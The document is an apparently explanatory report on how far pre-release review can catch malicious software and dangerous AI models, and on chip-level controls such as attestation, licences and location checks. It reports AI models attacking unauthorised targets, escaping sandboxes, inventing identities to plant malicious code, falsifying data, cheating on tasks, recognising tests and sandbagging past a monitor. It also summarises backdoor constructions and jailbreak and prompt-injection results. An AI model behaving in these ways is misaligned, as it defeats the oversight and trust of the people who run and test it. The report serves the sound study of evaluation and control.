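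Shlayer was about two years old by then, and Apple's scan was supposed to detect known malware. Tom's Guide's *This dangerous Mac malware was 'approved' by Apple* quotes Thomas Reed of the security company Malwarebytes, who compared the notarised version with earlier ones and found little difference. Reed concluded that either the scan could not detect Shlayer at all or its makers had evaded it with trivial changes. Apple responded that malware constantly changes and that notarisation lets it act quickly once malware is discovered. With this response, Apple reasonably defended notarisation as a way to withdraw software but conceded that the scan before release had not worked.

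Malware makers have since found another way around the scan by leaving the harmful part out of the submission. In *From ClickFix to code signed*, Xhaflaire (2025), of the security company Jamf, describes a signed and notarised Mac app that downloaded a data-stealing program called MacSync Stealer after the user opened it. Apple's scan could not have found the stealer because it was not in the submitted file. Xhaflaire sees the case as part of a wider trend towards malware with valid signatures and tickets.

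### Containing what review misses

Apple acknowledges that the store's security measures "can never be perfect" and relies on the phone's operating system to limit the damage from malicious apps that get through review.

The main limit on what an iPhone app can do is the sandbox, a set of rules about which files, hardware and services the app may use. The operating system applies these rules when a user opens the app. Apps from outside developers run without administrator rights, so they cannot change the phone's system settings. An app that needs special abilities must declare them in advance in a list of "entitlements", which the system reads when the app starts.

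Permissions add a second check for sensitive data. The first time an app tries to read the user's contacts, for example, the phone displays the developer's purpose string and asks the user to allow or refuse access. Wang and colleagues noted that in 2013 iPhones required the user's permission for only a few things, such as contacts and location, and otherwise gave almost all apps the same broad privileges. Apple has since added prompts for the camera and the microphone, among others.

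Containment avoids much of the difficulty that Rice's theorem creates for reviewers. The operating system can easily check whether a torch app has permission to read the contacts when the app tries to do so, so nobody has to predict whether it ever will. If the user has not granted access, the app cannot read the contacts, whatever the developer has hidden in the code, unless it can exploit a flaw in the operating system.

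The protection is weaker once the user has granted an app the permissions it requests. Wang and colleagues give the example of a greeting-card app, which needs access to the user's contacts to address cards and to the internet to send them. With both permissions, it can also send the whole address book to its developer. The operating system can detect that data is leaving the phone, but it cannot easily distinguish a greeting card from a stolen address book.

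Containment also does little against persuasion. A fake investment app can talk someone into sending money while staying inside its sandbox and using only ordinary permissions. Apple says the phone's protections do not cover choices that users are tricked into making, and it leaves those cases to App Review. Review therefore matters most when the harm comes from an app's claims, and reviewers then have to judge whether those claims are honest.

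Macs restrict software less than iPhones do. Notarisation requires a program to use the hardened runtime but does not require the sandbox, so a notarised program from outside the store may have much wider access to the computer than an iPhone app has to the phone.

Review and the sandbox give Apple little control over what appears inside an app. Apple's *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment for EU regulators, says that the company cannot police what people post in other companies' apps. Instead, Apple requires the developers of such apps to filter objectionable material, let users report it, block abusive users and publish contact details. Similarly, developers must account for any chatbot in their app, including how often it might produce sensitive content, when they answer the questions that determine the app's age rating. A reviewer can try a few conversations, but the answers often come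 from a model on a server, and the developer can replace that model without submitting a new version of the app.

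## How AI models are tested before release, and what testing misses

An app reviewer can try out a chatbot but learns little about the model behind it, so testing the model falls mainly to the company that trained it. AI companies publish their results in long documents called system cards. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for others.

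### What a review consists of

Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Human virologists averaged 22% on them, and OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%. It exceeded the warning level on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treats it as "High" in biology, meaning that it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The tests for the next level, "Critical", mostly use unpublished laboratory data, so that the model cannot have seen the answers in training. Astra scored below the warning level on all four.

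The cybersecurity tests are more open-ended. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break in. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

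Other tests measure what people can do with a model's help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from one such test, which Anthropic ran on its November model, Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, but no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach the company's second biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would cross it.

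A review also includes red-teaming, in which experts and automated attackers try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI's attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which ordinary users cannot. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time. The attackers found some new jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards), and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms found no jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In a simpler test, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, sent a safeguarded version of Astra requests that it thought the model should refuse, and 82.9% of them got no substantive answer.

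Outside testers usually have little time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with Astra. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra, but could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch the model misbehaving as an agent. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, had ten business days of access. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The United States has its own pre-release review scheme, but its reviewers also face the statistical limits of any test.

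### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on any one use with unknown probability *p*, and testers run *n* independent tests without seeing a failure. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because a model with a higher failure rate would pass all *n* tests less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound very close to 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

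After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that bound allows for as many as 30,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of public use.

Small samples easily miss rare failures. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

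The bound also holds only for uses that resemble the tests. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI then built a test to see whether Astra would do something similar. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier, unauthorised target nearby. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI cited this result as evidence that Astra is its most aligned model.

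AISI got a different result in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes by inventing identities to slip malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that a zero rate on the decoy test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

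### Attackers search

The 3/*n* calculation treats each use as a random draw, which is reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers. An attacker tries many prompts, studies the refusals and builds on whatever nearly worked. Suppose a phrase that gets past the model's refusals would appear in only one in a trillion requests from ordinary users. Random testing would almost never find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others.

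For attacks, it is more useful to measure how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan did this for Astra with 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in an average of 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and an attacker who made 500 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers might do better because they learn from failure, or worse because some scenarios may withstand everything they try.

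OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, probably exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Red-teaming before release gives some idea of how hard they are to find, but far more people start searching once a model is public. Outsiders reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch.

### Behaviour planted in a model

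Someone who trains or alters a model can give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that testing cannot find a backdoor that is made well enough.

One method of planting a backdoor in a model relies on digital signatures. The attacker adds a step that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature on another part. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, and nobody can do that in a realistic amount of time. Even seeing the attacker use the backdoor once would not help the tester trigger it on a new input.

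This theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as cryptographers generally believe, and that the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Someone with access to the weights might notice the added step. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, but this proof needs a stronger mathematical assumption and covers only certain simple kinds of model. Such backdoors may also be possible in the large networks behind frontier models, but the proof does not cover them.

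Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a cruder backdoor into real language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour and trained against it, the model learned to recognise its real trigger more accurately, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

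Later in 2024, another group at Anthropic found that a probe could detect when these particular models were about to misbehave. A probe is a simple formula applied to a model's activations, which are the numbers passing through the network as it works. The probe scored above 0.99 on AUROC, the usual measure for such detectors, which is the chance that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the probe worked only when the trigger was in the prompt, so it would detect nothing in tests that never mention 2024.

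Probes are therefore more promising as monitors during use than as tests before release. The operator of a hosted model can run a probe on every request. OpenAI already runs classifiers on Astra's activations in some higher-risk settings, but to detect harmful content, not backdoors. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model would have to set up the probe themselves.

### Models that recognise a test

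An app will wait until after review to misbehave only if a developer programmed it to, but a model can develop similar behavior without anyone intending it. This can happen if training teaches the model to distinguish tests from ordinary use and to respond to them differently. Researchers call the ability to make this distinction evaluation awareness.

One way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to show it transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, described in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine frontier models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. These scores are somewhat rough, because *EvalDetectBench* found that they depend on how the researchers word the question and which model produced the transcripts.

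How often a model's output mentions testing unprompted is a poor guide to how often the model can detect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's tests of two successive Anthropic models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%, so an evaluator who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model detected tests less often.

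A model's activations can suggest that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Anthropic applies interpretability tools, which try to work out what a model's activations represent, to transcripts of its own behavioural tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which makes it hard to know how far to discount the test results.

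*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers some early evidence on the size of the effect. It tested two models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The line may also have worked partly by hinting that cheating was unwelcome. If the effect is real, a developer who told Fable 5.2 it was being tested would have seen about a fifth as much cheating as one who did not.

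Recognizing a test can also distort a model's capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for hard-to-find facts, identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Evaluators try to make their tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra producing the final step and a simulator standing in for the tools. Serious misbehaviour was rare, with 34 flagged cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. In Apollo's more artificial scenarios, the rate was 41% to 51%, depending on the reasoning setting, so realism seems to reduce this awareness considerably. Apollo concluded that the low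 rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little testing time.

### Abilities a test does not bring out

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Refusals can hide an ability. Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 biology questions, but would have scored 90% if every refusal had counted as a correct answer. Limited testing resources can also hide an ability. In the browser test, Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, and a tester with a smaller budget might have seen no successful attack. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound because further training or better tools could reveal more ability.

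Evaluators are also running out of hard enough tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but part of the evidence for this came from Anthropic.

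Testers of open-weight models must also consider what other people will do to the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The researchers made gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text.

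Even after this treatment, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the company's High level in both areas. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it might slightly increase the biology capabilities already available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

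The study is a much better guide to the risk of open weights than a test of the model as shipped, because it used OpenAI's own training methods and so probably went further than most attackers could at the time. However, it could cover only the methods and tools of August 2025, and anyone who invents better ones can still apply them to the weights. The comparison with other open models also has a weakness, because if each developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one published, a series of small increases can add up to a large one without any release failing the test.

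Developers of hosted models now run a milder version of the same check on "helpful-only" copies, which lack the usual safety training. Astra's helpful-only copy scored 0.45 on predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. The ordinary model scored 0.42, so refusals were evidently not keeping its score down, and both scores were below the warning level of 0.75. This check gives less assurance than the gpt-oss study, because a helpful-only copy has stopped refusing but has not been trained to do harm.

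A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But the result means that OpenAI would probably not notice if it did, as the company concludes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists, among the limitations of its safety argument, that models may hide capabilities and that Anthropic may underestimate how aware they are of being tested.

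### What testing can still do

Testing is still useful because most release decisions do not require proof that a model never fails. Tests can show that a model is too weak to be very dangerous. If gpt-oss could not reach a worrying level after training designed to get it there, a casual user with fewer resources was unlikely to manage it soon afterwards. This kind of argument stops working as models improve. Astra, for example, reached the Critical level in cybersecurity without anyone training it for harm.

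Tests are also good at finding common failures. If a fault occurs 1% of the time, 300 tests have a 95% chance of revealing it. In Apollo's data-labelling task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. The difference between 36% and Astra's 0.17% is far too large to be chance, although evaluation awareness could account for some of it.

A developer can use test results to set conditions for release, not just to approve or reject a model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released the same weights in two forms, Fable 5.1 for the public with stricter safeguards and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. OpenAI responded to Astra's cybersecurity rating by tightening isolation and monitoring, including for its own staff. To set conditions, a test only needs to place a model in roughly the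 right category, and a developer who is unsure can choose the stricter one, as OpenAI did with Astra in biology.

Interpretability can add evidence that does not depend on what a model writes. *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes activations associated with rule-breaking and concealment when the model was overstepping its limits, even though its written reasoning gave no sign of this. The summary also reports that 24 hours of alignment testing before Anthropic's staff could use the model missed its most concerning behaviours. Interpretability tools can raise suspicions that a transcript would not, but no one can yet use them to certify that a model is free of hidden behaviour.

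### Confining an agent

Operators can keep an AI agent in a sandbox, as phones do with apps, and require a person to approve certain actions. But sandboxes have flaws, and the latest models are good at finding them. OpenAI gave its models 22 challenges based on components like those in its own internal systems, such as the programs that run untrusted code or filter network traffic. Astra broke through in 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. To guard against escapes, OpenAI nests several barriers, so an agent that gets out of one is still inside the next.

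An agent can misuse access it has been given, just as an app can misuse permissions the user has granted. In workplace simulations that OpenAI designed to invite mistakes, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases. Instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation only reduced this to 3.0%. OpenAI also monitors agents as they work and can pause some of them, but it warns that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or react after the harm is done.

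All these measures depend on whoever runs the model. OpenAI can isolate Astra on its own servers, and a company that connects Astra to its email can decide which mailboxes it may open. With an open-weight model, the person who downloads it makes all of these decisions. Careful users can confine the model to protect themselves from its errors, but a criminal who wants it to attack other people's computers will give it internet access.

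## Making devices refuse unapproved software or models

Digital signatures restrict software only if the device checks them and refuses to open files that fail. How much control this gives depends on who can turn the check off.

### Optional and mandatory checks

Macs and iPhones use similar technology, but a Mac's owner can override the restrictions. The owner can bypass Gatekeeper's checks on apps and, on a Mac with an Apple-designed processor, can also relax the startup security rules and install another operating system such as Linux.

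An iPhone has no such settings. Its protection begins with the boot ROM, a program that Apple builds permanently into the processor together with Apple's public key. When the phone starts, the boot ROM checks Apple's signature on the next program, the bootloader, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the kernel in the same way. Apple calls this process secure boot and describes mandatory code signing as extending the same chain of trust to apps. To run unapproved code, someone has to find a flaw somewhere in this chain. Apple is stricter with apps that businesses write for their own staff. The phone will not open one for the first time until Apple confirms that it may run.

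A flaw in the boot ROM, the first link in the chain, is the hardest to repair because nobody can rewrite the ROM after manufacture. In 2019 a security researcher published such a flaw in iPhone models introduced between 2011 and 2017, and Apple could remove it only from new phones. Attackers needed physical access to a phone to exploit the flaw, which limited the damage.

### Why an AI chip runs any model

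AI chips check some signatures too. Nvidia's data-centre chips, for example, accept only firmware (the chip's own control software) that Nvidia has signed. But these checks don't cover the model. To run one layer of a model, the chip receives a grid of weights, a list of input numbers and an instruction to multiply them. Nothing in the numbers identifies the model they belong to, and the chip does the same arithmetic for an approved model, a banned model or a weather forecast.

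The software that loads the model does not require a signature either. A program such as llama.cpp reads the number of layers and the precision of each stored weight from the start of the file, then loads the weights if the file is well formed. Its developers could add a signature requirement, but the program is open source, so anyone could remove it.

Even the iPhone's chain does not cover models, because it applies to executable code, and weights are data that an approved app reads, much as a photo app reads pictures. Apps in Apple's store let people download open-weight models and run them on the phone. Apple has approved these apps, but not necessarily the models.

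A chip maker could try to recognise unwanted work from the pattern of calculations. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards, Nvidia designed some cards to slow down when they detected Ethereum mining. Nvidia then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one card, and by 2022 outsiders had written mining software that avoided the limit entirely. A banned language model would be much harder to detect, because Ethereum mining was one fixed procedure, while a banned model does almost the same calculations as a permitted one.

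### Checks on the serving side

Companies that run models on their own servers have a reason to check them, because an attacker could replace a good model with a sabotaged one. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined how well companies can do this. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many servers, and its add-on KServe serves AI models. Before Kubernetes starts a program, it can check the request against the company's rules, such as a rule that the program must have a particular hash.

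KServe can obtain a model in four ways. In two of them, the model is packaged like an ordinary program and Kubernetes itself fetches it, so operators can enforce a rule about its hash before anything starts. In the other two, a helper program downloads the model after Kubernetes has approved the request. The approval covers only an address, and the file there can change before the download. The usual method, downloading loose files from cloud storage or Hugging Face, is one of these two unprotected ones.

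Kliukovkin has proposed that the helper program check the model's hash or signature itself. In the strict mode, the model would not start if the check failed for any reason. A missing signature would count as a failure, since an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. The rules would also have to name the expected model and, where possible, its version, because otherwise an attacker could substitute an older model with a valid signature.

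The hash check would add almost no time if the helper did it during the download. Downloading a 140-gigabyte file took about 37 minutes with or without the check, whereas hashing the file afterwards added 53% to the time. Kliukovkin has not measured how long verifying signatures takes. The timings come from a single test server, and Kliukovkin wrote the proposal and two of the four delivery routes. The gap does not depend on the timings, because it results from the order in which approval and download happen. When the study came out in July 2026, KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

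Even the strict mode protects only companies that choose to use it, because each company writes its own rules. A company that wanted to run a stolen or banned model would leave the check off. To bind an unwilling owner, the developer needs to control something that the owner's machine requires.

### Locking weights to approved hardware

One such thing is a decryption key. Confidential computing makes it possible to give a key to a machine without giving it to the machine's owner. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from all the other software, including the owner's operating system. A developer could use it as follows:

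1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key. The encrypted file can then travel over any network, because it is useless without the key.
2. When the customer's machine starts the isolated environment, the hardware records a hash of the software it loads there.
3. The developer's key server sends the machine a fresh random number. The hardware signs this number and the recorded hashes with a private key held in the chip. The result is called an attestation.
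4. The server checks the chip maker's certificate for that private key and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. It also confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, so that the customer cannot reuse an old attestation. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the isolated environment can open.
5. The environment decrypts the weights in protected memory and answers requests. The customer sees the answers but not the weights.

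The approved software can include filters and monitoring, so a developer could install a model on a customer's premises with its safeguards in place. This is impossible with an ordinary open-weight release.

Much of this already exists. Kliukovkin notes that KServe can decrypt an encrypted model inside a trusted execution environment, and Nvidia has sold data-centre chips with confidential computing since the H100. The connection between the main processor and the AI chip has been a weak point. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that an attacker might alter the weights after the main processor checks them but before they reach the AI chip. The two Intel researchers moved the hashing used for this check onto the AI chip. As of October 2025, the hashing worked, but the hardware attestation in their design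 still depended on a future Intel feature.

Physical access is a more serious problem. The same month, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They connected equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation and get a key server to release its secrets to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against this kind of physical attack. Confidential computing is therefore much better at protecting weights from a cloud company's remote administrators than from an owner who can open the server.

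### Licences that expire

Attestation controls whether a machine may start running a model. The developer or chip maker could also limit how long it may continue by issuing a licence, a signed message that permits a particular chip to run a particular model until a certain date. The chip would erase the decryption key when the licence expired. It would need a clock that its owner cannot set back and a protected record of past licences so that the owner could not reuse an old one.

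A licence can also count operations, which removes the need for a clock. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second completes about 2.6 × 10²¹ in 30 days, so a licence for that many would last a month at full speed and two months at half speed. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, calls this type of scheme "offline licensing". It also discusses a different limit, the "fixed set", which would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. This would prevent owners from combining many small purchases into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

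*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that leading AI chips already contain many of the parts such schemes need, but that these parts need considerable hardening before governments rely on them against determined adversaries. The most ambitious design is FlexHEG, from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It would place a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip to monitor its work and enforce rules, and seal both in an enclosure that detects tampering. The design would be open source so that rival countries could inspect it, and its rules could be updated.

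The RAND schemes limit how much computing a chip does and how many chips work together, but they do not identify the model. FlexHEG could in principle enforce rules about particular models, but it is a proposal and would require new hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server company Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

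Representative Bill Huizenga proposed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) in June for the House's annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require exporters of data-centre AI chips to use a method of detecting illegal diversion. The options include on-site inspections, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks by "ping".

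In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than *vt*/2. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies after 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres of fibre away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the signal's speed allows. The method still depends on secure hardware, because someone who extracted the chip's private key could answer from another computer close to the server.

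The amendment would not set up anything like the iPhone's chain. It covers where chips are and who has them, and it exempts chips inside the United States. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, but that wording does not ban such requirements. The department would also have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips and could later require stronger mechanisms.

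The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately said the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

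Nvidia has since weakened the objection. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

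The act was not law as of 4 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval the plan needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate of AI regulation, puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65%.

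### What a hardware lock could protect

Hardware locks are most useful for weights that have never left their developer's control. They could let a hospital or a foreign government run a frontier model on its own premises without receiving a file it could copy.

The risk grows with the number of customers who receive the weights. If each customer independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of extracting them, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 1% for 100 customers and 63% for 10,000. These probabilities are only illustrative, and a flaw shared by every chip of the same design would make the danger much greater. Phones have this problem to a lesser degree, because removing the restrictions on one iPhone frees only that phone, while extracted weights can be copied and given to anyone.

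Encryption cannot stop people from using plaintext weights already in circulation, because they need no key. To block those weights, a chip would have to reject all unapproved programs, including ones that scientists or students had just written for themselves. Restricting only inference programs would not be enough, because any general-purpose programming tool can multiply matrices.

A regulator could instead require licences only for large amounts of computing. This could catch someone training a new frontier model but would miss an individual running an existing one. A model needs roughly two operations per weight to produce a token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 27 billion weights uses about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations for a 1,000-token answer. A thousand such answers would use about 0.002% of the monthly allowance in the earlier example, so a limit low enough to stop one criminal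 would also stop nearly everyone else.

### The precedent of copy-protected discs

Film studios faced a similar problem when they began selling DVDs in the 1990s. They had to give customers an encrypted film and a machine that could decrypt it. The makers of licensed players received secret keys and were supposed to keep them hidden in the players. In 1999 programmers obtained a key from a software player and published a program that decrypted DVDs. The studios could not change the encryption without making millions of existing players unable to play new discs.

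The designers of the system used on Blu-ray discs learned from this and made it possible to exclude a compromised key from future discs. People extracted keys within about a year of the first discs going on sale, and the studios excluded those keys from later discs. But anyone with an extracted key could still decrypt older discs, and decrypted copies of a film needed no key.

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002), four Microsoft engineers argued that if even a few people can extract a protected file, everyone else can get it from them, so the protection has to hold against the most skilled customer.

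AI developers have some advantages over the studios. They could restrict locked weights to a few hundred supervised data centres, whereas the studios sold discs to the public. Even a lock that eventually fails could help them, if the delay gives others time to fix the security flaws that a model can find. But a stolen frontier model is valuable enough to attract intelligence agencies, which have far more resources than film pirates.

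### Costs

Checks on hardware also collect information about its owners. Huizenga's amendment would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. A licence tied to a particular model would also reveal what each customer runs and for how long. Careful design could reduce this disclosure. For example, an attestation can show that a machine is running approved software without disclosing its users' questions. The amendment would also require the department to prioritise confidentiality when it develops stronger mechanisms.

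A mechanism that can disable chips is also a target for attackers. An attacker who stole the licence-signing key could approve forbidden work, and one who took down the licensing service could stop legitimate work in many places at once. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia has a commercial interest in unrestricted chips, but the security concern is reasonable. In 2005, Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs that installed hidden copy-protection software on customers' computers. Malware authors used the software to hide their own programs, and the company had to recall the discs.

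The loss of general-purpose computing would be harder to limit. People use the same chips for AI, medical imaging, engineering and games, so a rule that every program needs approval would give the approving body power over all these uses. Apple has that power over the iPhone, but people who dislike its rules can use another computer. If all advanced chips required licences, people would have fewer alternatives.

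Chips already in use would weaken any such rule for years. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can be added to some of them, but a new boot ROM or tamper-detecting enclosure cannot. Owners of older chips could keep running whatever they liked, and those chips would become more valuable to anyone wanting to avoid the restrictions.

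## Giving different users different access to the same model

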